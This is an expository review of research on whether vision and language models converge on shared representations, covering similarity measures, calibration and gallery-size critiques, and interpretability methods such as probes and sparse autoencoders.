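*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data and objectives they learn from. The name refers to Plato's view that physical objects are imperfect shadows of ideal forms; in the hypothesis, the shadows are pictures and sentences. *Are AI Models Escaping Plato's Cave?*, an introduction to the idea, lists three pressures that could make models converge: task generality, model capacity and simplicity bias. Roughly, a model that has to solve many tasks has fewer solutions to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find a good one, and training favours simple ones.

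Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which starts from how often events occur together. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two events a and b is

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose swans appear in 1% of scenes, lakes in 5%, and both in 0.4%. The pair is eight times as common as it would be if swans and lakes were independent, so its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 8 ≈ 2.1. A contrastive model learns to distinguish observations that occur together from random pairs. After ideal training, the dot product of its vectors for two observations equals their PMI plus a constant.

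*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) sets out the argument on the assumption that each sensor is a bijection, meaning every event produces exactly one observation and every observation comes from exactly one event. Replacing events with pictures or words then only renames them. Swans and lakes occur together as often as before, so the table of PMI values is the same for both models. A complete table of dot products determines a set of vectors up to rotation and reflection, so the two models should end up with the same arrangement of vectors. If the assumptions held, the interface would affect neither the content nor the format of what the models learn.

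Real sensors do not meet the condition. Many different pictures fit the caption "a swan on a lake", and image encoders retain traces of the camera used, which captions rarely mention. Most language models also train on a different objective from the one in the argument. The argument therefore describes an ideal case, and only measurements can show how close real models come to it.

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared which items each model placed close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models.

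### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item i, let A(i) be the k items closest to it in the vision model and B(i) the k items closest to it in the language model. With n items, the score is

(1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

It is 1 if the two models always choose the same neighbours and 0 if they never share one.

In a simplified example, each model places five image-caption pairs on a line. Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

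- vision model: heron 0, swan 1, rowing boat 3, ferry 7, bridge 12
- language model: heron 0, swan 2, bridge 5, ferry 9, rowing boat 10

With k = 2, the neighbours are as follows.

| Item | Vision model | Language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | swan, rowing boat | swan, bridge | 0.5 |
| Swan | heron, rowing boat | heron, bridge | 0.5 |
| Rowing boat | swan, heron | ferry, bridge | 0 |
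| Ferry | rowing boat, bridge | rowing boat, bridge | 1 |
| Bridge | ferry, rowing boat | swan, ferry | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5, which is the score expected by chance. Each model picks two of the four other items, so two unrelated models would share half their neighbours on average. For k neighbours among n items, the chance score is k/(n − 1).

Huh and colleagues used k = 10, which gives a chance overlap of about 0.01 with 1,024 items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 on the same items between DINOv2 and OpenLlama-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model. On average, the two models share 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, which is far more than chance, though most of the neighbours differ.

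### Why larger models agree more by chance

Not every measure has such a convenient chance level. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the items at once. In its linear form it is

CKA = |C_XY|² / (|C_XX| |C_YY|)

where C_XY contains the covariance between every dimension of one representation and every dimension of the other, C_XX and C_YY do the same within each representation, and |C|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

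Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wider models score higher on CKA even when they have nothing in common. Suppose two models produce independent random vectors with d dimensions each. A finite sample never gives covariances of exactly zero. With n items, each of the d² squared entries of C_XY averages 1/(n − 1), so together they come to about d²/n. The denominator is about d + d²/n, which makes the expected score roughly

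d / (n + d)

For 1,024 items, this chance level is 0.43 when the width d is 768 and 0.80 when d is 4,096. The activations of real networks vary much more in some directions than in others, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap depends on the number of neighbours k and the number of items n, not on width.

Deeper models also tend to get higher agreement scores by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 24-layer model and a 60-layer model have 1,440. The highest of 1,440 chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of 144. In a simulation with random activations, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum CKA scores for models with 128 layers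 than for models with two.

Their correction estimates what each pair of models would score if the captions had no connection with the images.

1. Shuffle the captions, using the same order in every layer of the language model.
2. Compare all pairs of layers again and record the highest score.
3. Repeat this 200 times and put the 200 results in order together with the real score.
4. Take the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest, as the threshold τ.

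If s is the real score and 1 is the maximum, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below the threshold. For example, a small pair of models with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets a calibrated score of 0.20. A large pair with 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65 gets only 0.14, although its raw score is higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of points after rotating one to fit the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only small distances showed no alignment after calibration. The models therefore agree on which items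 are close, but not on how close they are.

Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They see it as refining the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbourhoods, but the reverse does not hold. The correction does not undermine Huh and colleagues' main evidence, which relies on a neighbour measure. They proposed that measure because they had seen only a weak trend with CKA.

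A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that calibrated CKA still rises with language model size, both at middle depth and at the last layer, when activations are preprocessed as in the original study. That preprocessing caps extreme activation values, which might otherwise dominate CKA. The calibration is strong evidence that raw CKA exaggerated the trend, but it is unclear whether any global convergence remains.

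### More candidates, fewer shared neighbours

The original test let each model choose neighbours from only 1,024 items, a set that Koepke and colleagues call the gallery. In such a small gallery, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing better is available. The closest items to a photograph of a car may be the few other vehicles. In a larger gallery, both models might find good matches but choose different items, with the vision model finding a car in the same pose and the language model finding a caption about the same make of car.

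After removing near-duplicates, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the gallery to a million Wikipedia images and then to 15 million images from the web. Between DINOv2 and OpenLlama-3B, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Pairs of models for the same kind of data, such as OpenLlama models with 3 and 13 billion parameters, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries. One of these pairs, DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, differs in training method and data, so similar training alone doesn't explain their agreement.

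With 15 million items, the overlap expected by chance is below one in a million, so 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that this doesn't show convergence, since identical representations would agree however many items there were. When they increased k in proportion to the gallery, keeping it at 1% of the items, the overlap hardly changed.

Both results can arise when models agree only about broad categories. For example, two models might sort items into the same 100 categories but arrange the items within each category in unrelated ways.

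| Gallery | Items per category | Overlap at k = 10 | Overlap at k = 1% of gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 0.001 | about 1 |

With 1,000 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours cover practically its whole category, so the models must agree. With a million items, each model's ten neighbours come from about 10,000 in the category, so the models will rarely share any. Real models agree less than this at the category level, but their agreement scores also fall as the number of items grows.

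In Koepke and colleagues' view, this distinction means that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found after calibration is coarse too, since ten neighbours among 1,024 items make up about 1% of the gallery. They regard it and the global agreement that disappeared as two views of the same overlap in broad categories. The two studies are compatible, because calibration corrects for chance while a larger gallery requires finer distinctions. Results on small sets of classes also fit this view, since telling trucks from frogs requires only coarse agreement. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched pictures to words without any paired examples by lining up the distances in the two models. Their method reached 51.1% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

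Whether agreement rises with capability also depends on resolution. On the original 1,024 items, more capable language models agree more with DINOv2. With a million items, this trend disappears at k = 10 but returns when k is 1% of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original items. When capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average would have. With two measures closer to text prediction, the old trend partly continued. The vision models were all versions of DINOv2, so a newer kind of vision model might still agree more with newer language models.

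### Longer captions

Poor captions could also explain the drop in larger galleries. A short caption may omit the car's pose, and then no language model could use it. Comparing two language models does not rule this out, because both receive the same incomplete captions and can still agree with each other.

To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet. Longer captions increased the agreement between the vision and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The team measured agreement with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two rankings. DINOv2 scored about 0.82 with DINOv3 and about 0.95 with another DINOv2 model. The language models' agreement with the vision models was only 51% to 58% as high as the agreement between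 vision models. On CKA, which is most sensitive to the few directions in which the items vary most, it was 83% to 92% as high.

Short captions therefore leave out content, and the rest of the gap between vision and language models seems to be largely due to format. The comparison with longer captions is controlled, since the pictures and models stayed the same. But missing content could still explain some of the remaining gap, because even 500 words do not specify every texture and angle in a photograph.

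The evidence is less clear for Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the disagreement is mainly about fine details. In support of it, agreement on RSA was 0.75 when they reduced each representation to its three main directions, and fell to 0.55 as they restored the others. But within single ImageNet classes, language models agreed with vision models 77% to 85% as much as vision models agreed with each other. When the researchers compared only the average positions of the classes, agreement was 0.79 across modalities and 0.94 for the least similar vision models, a ratio of 84%. In relative terms, the gap is therefore about as large between classes as within them.

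The researchers also found that neighbour overlap fell as they added captions for each picture, even when they counted any caption of the right picture as a match. The measure assumes that each picture has exactly one caption. In a dataset with 11 captions per picture, the captions closest to a given one often describe the same picture, while the closest picture is necessarily a different one. The researchers treat the drop as a flaw in the measure, not as evidence that the models disagree.

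### Which items are close, and how close

Local and global measures often differ in a second way. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which items are close, while CKA also depends on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates the two.

As a global counterpart to neighbour overlap, they use the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. For items on a line, the tree simply links each item to the next. In the five-item example, the trees are

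- vision model: heron – swan – rowing boat – ferry – bridge
- language model: heron – swan – bridge – ferry – rowing boat

They share three of four links (heron–swan, bridge–ferry and ferry–rowing boat), so the score is 0.75. Randomly reassigned captions would give 0.4 on average.

You and colleagues then added a requirement that distances agree. If a shared link has length d₁ in one model and d₂ in the other, after scaling, it counts as

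exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

instead of 1. Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold in the calibration, and smaller values are stricter. The table shows what a link with a 10% difference in length counts for, and how much of the original agreement remained across the same 204 model pairs that Gröger and colleagues used.

| Tolerance τ | Value of a link with a 10% difference | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
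|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the drop alone isn't very informative. It is more informative that the trend with model size also flattened for both measures. Without the distance requirement, both measures rose with model size after calibration. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

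The evidence for global convergence is weaker than their comparison suggests. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up about 88% of those that the vision and language models share in that study. So most of the agreement on trees is agreement on nearest neighbours, which would also explain why the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.968 in You and colleagues' data. All of this work used the original 1,024 items, so Koepke and colleagues' point about coarse structure applies here too.

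*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) varies the interface in a more controlled way, using artificial languages that share the upper rules of a grammar but differ in the lower ones, which produce the symbols. It compares small transformers trained on these languages with an exact calculation of the best possible predictions. It favours local measures of similarity, citing Gröger and colleagues' finding that global ones such as CKA give the Platonic hypothesis only limited support. Because neighbour overlap depends on sample size, it also uses a measure based on how highly one model's nearest neighbours rank in the other. Any convergence in this setting has a known cause, the shared upper rules. Pictures and captions share such a cause only to the extent that they describe the same things.

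### Smells, textures and movements in text-only models

Comparisons of whole representations do not show which kinds of information text lacks. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) investigates this question by comparing models with people on about 4,442 English words. People in two earlier surveys had rated each word on up to 18 scales. Seven scales measured properties not tied to a specific sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how strongly people experience the concept through a sense, such as smell or touch, and five measured how strongly they experience it by moving a part of the body.

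The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learnt from text alone, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learnt from images. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Across the four models, this was so in

- 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales
- 4 of 24 on the senses
- 2 of 20 on movement

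GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and movement. When Xu and colleagues compared how similar the models and people considered pairs of words, the models again matched people best on the general scales. The match was clearly worst on movement for the two OpenAI models, but did not differ significantly between the senses and movement for the two Google models. The pattern hardly changed after accounting for how concrete each word is. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe movements in text, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

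One estimate of the effect of images is based on how closely each scale correlates with the visual scale in human ratings. Imageability correlates with it at 0.69, for example, and taste has almost no correlation. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that correlate strongly with the visual one, and the strength of that correlation explained 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because things people can touch are usually visible too.

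The pattern is some evidence that images helped, because a model that was better in general would not obviously improve most on visual scales. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the companies did not disclose enough about training to isolate the effect of images, so this is not a controlled test. All four models are several generations old. As in the tests of spatial viewpoint, the ratings measure the models' answers, not their internal representations.

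### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

According to the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis of Bosch and colleagues, models agree because they share constraints. The models tested so far share many. In most studies, the vision models learn from photographs people took of places where people live, often labelled with categories people named. Language models learn from text about the same places. Most of the networks are also transformers or convolutional networks. Their agreement may therefore arise because researchers have sampled a small, human-centred part of the range of possible models.

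Differences matter as much as similarities for the Platonic hypothesis. Bosch and colleagues point out that many differences are systematic, so they do not look like mere errors. For example, most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Bosch and colleagues also cite evidence that better models do not always match the brain better. This is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which predicts that agreement rises with capability.

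Much of this is compatible with the convergence hypothesis. The hypothesis is about how models will develop, so systematic differences between today's systems do not contradict it. Differences in available information do not contradict it either, because the co-occurrence argument applies only when the sensors preserve all the information. According to Koepke and colleagues, Huh and colleagues already expected that sensors that lose information would limit agreement, but left open how much this limit matters.

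A defender of the strong version must hold that systems with the same information would come to share representations if they grew large enough, even if they had different goals or ways of acting. Bosch and colleagues lean towards the view that the representations would stay different, but consider such extreme cases unhelpful for explaining the differences that researchers observe. They concede that some representations may be universal, since vision, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, and that separate systems can arrive at similar solutions when their constraints overlap only at a deep level. They also allow that a huge model might combine every Umwelt, although they expect that it would need some way of selecting the relevant part.

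These concessions make the hypothesis hard to refute, because the constraints are so varied that almost any agreement could come from a shared one. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, for example, reports that seven independently trained models of how atoms interact organise chemical elements in the same periodic pattern, despite different architectures and training data. All seven have essentially the same task, so Bosch and colleagues could attribute the result to that, even though it looks like good evidence for convergence well beyond photographs and captions.

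The hypothesis would be easier to test if researchers specified in advance how much two models' constraints overlap and used that to predict how closely the models would agree. Bosch and colleagues recommend training models on less human-centred data, including smell and echolocation, and with a wider range of architectures and objectives. An experiment could train models of several sizes on the same recordings but for different purposes. If the differences between models trained for different purposes shrank steadily with size, that would favour convergence. If they levelled off well above the difference between two runs with the same purpose, that would favour the Umwelt hypothesis. Models that act would be especially useful to test, because the form of the output mattered so much in the grid-cell and addition experiments. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes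 that there has been very little research on convergence in models that predict the results of actions.

### Reality or human practice

The measurements do not show what models would be converging on. *Reality and Practice*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, accepts both that models are converging and Huh and colleagues' mathematics, but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues mainly that the mathematics compares items only with one another, and that the arrangement on which ideal models would agree is a table of co-occurrences in the data.

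The figure of 0.4% for swans with lakes, for example, depends on which scenes people photograph and write about. If photographers took fewer pictures of lakes, the PMI would change even if swans lived in the same places as before. *Reality and Practice* therefore draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy and describes categories as useful groupings whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways but need not all share any one feature. Pictures and words match because people use both in the same activities, under the same physical constraints. The geometry they share reflects people's habits at one point in time, and those habits keep changing.

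Ramidi and Scharp also accept that different kinds of data lead to similar structure, but deny that this similarity reveals a fundamental level of reality. It could come from the algorithms that produce the embeddings, from the way human brains process information or from environments on Earth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a pattern of activations appears for both swans and white plastic bags on water, it could represent swans and sometimes be wrong, or it could correctly represent "swan or bag". Agreement between two models does not settle this, because both may respond to bags as well as swans.

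A defender's simplest reply is to keep the prediction that models converge but drop the metaphysics. On this modest reading, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* also considers, models converge on a statistical model of their data, whatever the nature of the reality behind it. Huh and colleagues' own phrase, "a shared statistical model of reality", is close to this. A bolder defender can answer that human practice itself responds to the world. For example, people photograph swans on lakes because swans live there, and changing that habit would not make swans common in deserts.

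The two interpretations suggest different predictions about data from different periods or cultures. If practice determines the shared geometry, models trained on nineteenth-century text should differ systematically from models trained on recent text, even for things that have not changed, such as swans. A realist would expect these differences to shrink as each collection grew and covered more of the world. Comparing models trained on collections of several sizes from each period would show how much of the geometry depends on the habits of the people who produced the data.

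## What probes and sparse autoencoders can miss

Similarity scores compare whole representations, so they can't show which variables a model encodes. Researchers look for individual variables with probes and sparse autoencoders, but either can mislead if the model arranges its information in a format or frame of reference the researcher didn't expect.

### Probes that learn the labels themselves

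A probe may succeed because it has learnt the task from its own training examples, even if the model had not worked out the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with the random-label control described earlier, which they call a control task. They applied it to part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, to be used wherever the word occurred. "Ferry", for example, might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learnt these tags from text, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

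| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large non-linear one could have memorised most of its answers. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to encode a variable best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

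Random tags are an imperfect control, because they depend on the identity of the word, which the model does encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising thousands of arbitrary word-tag pairs takes many bits, even if the probe eventually gets them right.

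A probe's control should hold the most likely shortcut constant, which in a sequence is often position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

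A similar control would suit probes for line length. Shuffling the character counts among tokens that are the same number of tokens after the last newline would show whether a probe decodes the character count or only the token count.

### Labels in the wrong frame

Control tasks can't show that a probe failed because its labels use the wrong frame of reference. Linear probes trained to classify Othello-GPT's pieces as black or white failed for this reason, since the model encodes each piece as the current player's or the opponent's. Researchers can guard against this error by relabelling the variable in another frame of reference and repeating the test.

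1. List the frames the model might use, such as positions relative to the surroundings, the actor, the viewer or the current step.
2. Collect examples in which these frames give different labels. If a robot's camera never moves, for instance, "left of the camera" and "near the west wall" may always coincide.
3. Train a probe for each frame, with the same architecture and amount of training data, and compare their selectivity. Raw accuracy can mislead because some labels are easier to guess.
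4. Train a larger, non-linear probe on each set of labels. If it succeeds with all of them while a linear probe succeeds with only one, the information is present and the model probably favours that frame.
5. Change the activations in a way that should affect the output differently depending on the frame.

Comparing linear probes can show which frame a model uses only if converting between the frames takes more than a weighted sum. Colour in Othello is a product of two variables, and converting room coordinates to a viewer's coordinates involves products such as x cos θ. But a cup's position relative to a gripper is c − g, the cup's position minus the gripper's. If a model encodes both positions linearly, a linear probe can also read the relative position, whichever frame the model uses.

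An intervention can test whether activations encode a cup's position along a track or its distance from the gripper. Suppose the cup is at 40 centimetres and the gripper is at 10. The researcher copies the activations that encode the cup into a run where the gripper starts at 20. The gripper should stop at 40 if they encode the cup's position, or at 50 if they encode its distance from the gripper.

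Erasing a direction is a weaker test, because the model may also encode the variable elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) says in its subtitle that "single-direction ablation is not a necessity test". Training a new probe after erasing the direction shows whether the variable is still readable.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, automates part of the relabelling. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target z, such as a year. Modell's method also chooses a function f of that target, by minimising the average of

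(f(z) − w·h − b)²

over f, w and b, where h is the activation vector. It requires f to have mean zero and variance one, which rules out the useless solution f = 0, and it penalises functions that bend sharply. It then looks for further functions that are uncorrelated with those it has already found. For a compass bearing, it could find the sine and cosine without being told to look for them.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and found several functions of the release date that a linear probe could read, some more accurately than the date itself. Together, these functions roughly separated the decades. The functions found for places in the United States separated many of the states. Moving activations along the curve for time also changed the release years the model gave, which suggests the model uses this curve.

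This method still depends on the variable z that the researcher supplies. If z is only a disc's colour, f can only distinguish black from white. If z also includes the player to move, the method can find the function "mine".

Even a successful probe can leave the frame undecided. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model activations as a linear transformation of

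f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where each f stands for a word, each r for its role in the sentence, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. A linear probe can extract the word in a given role. Zhang and McCoy built such probes from the formula, and they performed about as well as trained ones on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". But the subject always comes first in these sentences, so the role could be "subject" or "first person mentioned". Sentences such as "the chef was seen by the actor" would help to separate the two.

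### A circle divided into ten features

Suppose a model encodes wind direction as an angle on a circle. A sparse autoencoder might learn ten features, each most active over its own 36 degrees. A researcher who reads the texts that activate them might label one "northerly winds" and another "south-westerly winds", but no single feature would represent wind direction as a whole. Similarly, automatic labels for character-count features in language models have often left out the character count.

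The training objective can favour this division. With n evenly spaced directions on a circle of radius 1, a sparse autoencoder can in principle reconstruct every point exactly from the two nearest directions. The average sum of the feature strengths, which the objective penalises, is then

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

Four features already reconstruct the circle perfectly, but adding more reduces the penalty, from 1.27 with four features to 1.03 with ten and 1.01 with 24.

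Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on an artificial circle. With 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature covered an arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of features. They are concerned that common manifolds could use up features that might otherwise represent rarer concepts. In one simulation, where the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

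The problem largely disappeared when the distance from the centre varied as well as the angle. The autoencoders then gained little from more than about two features per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, because features in real models vary in strength. A likely reason is that a feature becomes active when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so it can't mark out the same narrow arc at every radius. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a feature covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1, 63 degrees at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5.

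Language models seem to fall between these extremes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and examined known manifolds, including those for years, days and colours. Ideally, a few features would span the space containing each manifold, and all of them would help to reconstruct every point on it. Instead, the autoencoders needed many more features than the space had dimensions, and these features covered overlapping regions, with some redundant. On the manifold for years, most of the autoencoders learnt some features for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade.

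### Putting the circle back together

Dividing a manifold among features does not destroy it. When T-Tech kept only the space spanned by selected position features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the curve for character counts nearly matched the original. The difficulty is identifying which features represent parts of the same manifold.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A map position could be reducible, because latitude and longitude might be roughly independent. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because x² + y² is constant. Engels and colleagues grouped the features of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the similarity of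 their directions, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century.

Researchers tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations of the days of the week to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, they replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and averaged out the rest of the activations at that token. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the token's activations. In Mistral, a circle found through a sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as one found with a probe, and it also worked two layers earlier, where the probe's circle had almost no effect. A sparse autoencoder can therefore help find a variable that no single feature represents.

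Grouping features by the similarity of their directions can miss features that belong together. When ten features are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81, so a chain of similar pairs connects all ten. With only four features, neighbours are at right angles and have a similarity of zero, so this method would not group them.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features by when they are active. They used the Ising model from physics to estimate how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together or separately, after accounting for how common each feature is and for indirect links through other features. Features that cover separate arcs of a circle are rarely active together, so strong negative links also show that features belong to the same group. In a small test with only nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, this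 method separated the groups clearly, while grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not. The method also found a previously unidentified manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call such grouping a workaround until better methods exist.

### When separate features are the right answer

Finding that a model arranges the seven weekdays in a circle does not show that it represents anything between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's representation towards Sunday, which suggested that the weekday circle also represents the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts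 of similar size.

Moving the activations halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, the activations mostly moved from one day's position towards the centre of the circle, rather than along the arc between the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, a sparse autoencoder with one feature per day would describe these states better than a single continuous variable.

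They caution that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to quantities such as colour. The interface may also contribute to the pattern of seven states, since each weekday is a single token in all three models they studied. When they removed weekday names from the possible outputs, the pattern became weaker but did not disappear.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend separate features more generally. They propose that representations are sums of atomic features, and that larger sparse autoencoders recover more of them in order of frequency. They tested autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger autoencoder. Broad features that split in medium-sized autoencoders sometimes returned in larger ones.

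These results are strong evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only split the same concepts more finely. They are weaker evidence about continuous quantities, because Peng and colleagues tested hierarchies of prefixes, geography and species. The remaining 30% could include manifolds that different dictionaries divide in different places, but this is speculative.

### Matching features across tokenisers

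If a feature describes the world rather than the tokeniser, a model with a different tokeniser should have it too. Peng and colleagues compare features by their directions or by the inputs that activate them. Directions can't be compared between separately trained models, because each model has its own coordinate system. Comparing inputs can work, but the researcher has to choose a unit of input that both models share.

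Take the two splits of "nightjar" from earlier, night | jar and ni | gh | t | j | ar, and suppose each model has a feature for birds that is active on the word's last token. The features are active on the second token in one model and the fifth in the other, so a token-by-token comparison fails. Assigning each activation to the characters it covers gives three letters in one model and two in the other, with two in common. The F1 score, which is twice the overlap divided by the total, is then

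2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8

Comparing whole words raises the score to 1. But larger units can hide differences that the tokenisers cause, such as a feature for the fragment "gh". Researchers also need to correct for chance, as with similarity scores, because the best of 100,000 candidates may match quite well by accident.

Peng and colleagues largely avoid the problem of token boundaries because their models produce one embedding for each text. Sparse autoencoders trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their features. However, these comparisons were between autoencoders for the same model, so they do not show that the same features would appear with a different tokeniser.

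T-Tech measured position in characters, which are the same for every tokeniser, and counted any token containing a newline as a newline. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, the 20 features most sensitive to position peaked at positions spread across almost the whole line. The models therefore appear to share a set of features for position in the line, although individual features need not match one to one. The models also share a lot of training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokeniser, and it doesn't cover other types of input.

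### Whether human words are enough

In the 2025 position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and models have different concepts, so describing models will require new words. Some would name concepts that models have and people lack, and others would teach models precise human concepts. As a demonstration, they introduce new words that control the length and variety of a language model's answers.

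The cases where researchers have identified the variable only partly support this position. The researchers who initially missed these variables were testing the wrong ones, and once they found the right ones, ordinary English such as "characters since the last newline" and "mine" was adequate to describe them. The manifold for scientific uncertainty was also easy to name after Bhalla and colleagues had grouped its features.

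Researchers are more likely to report what they can describe. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, and the circle for days came 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. Eight groups scored higher than all three, and Engels and colleagues say they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring features. Such unexplained cases are better evidence for the vocabulary argument than the familiar successes, though some may have no useful interpretation.

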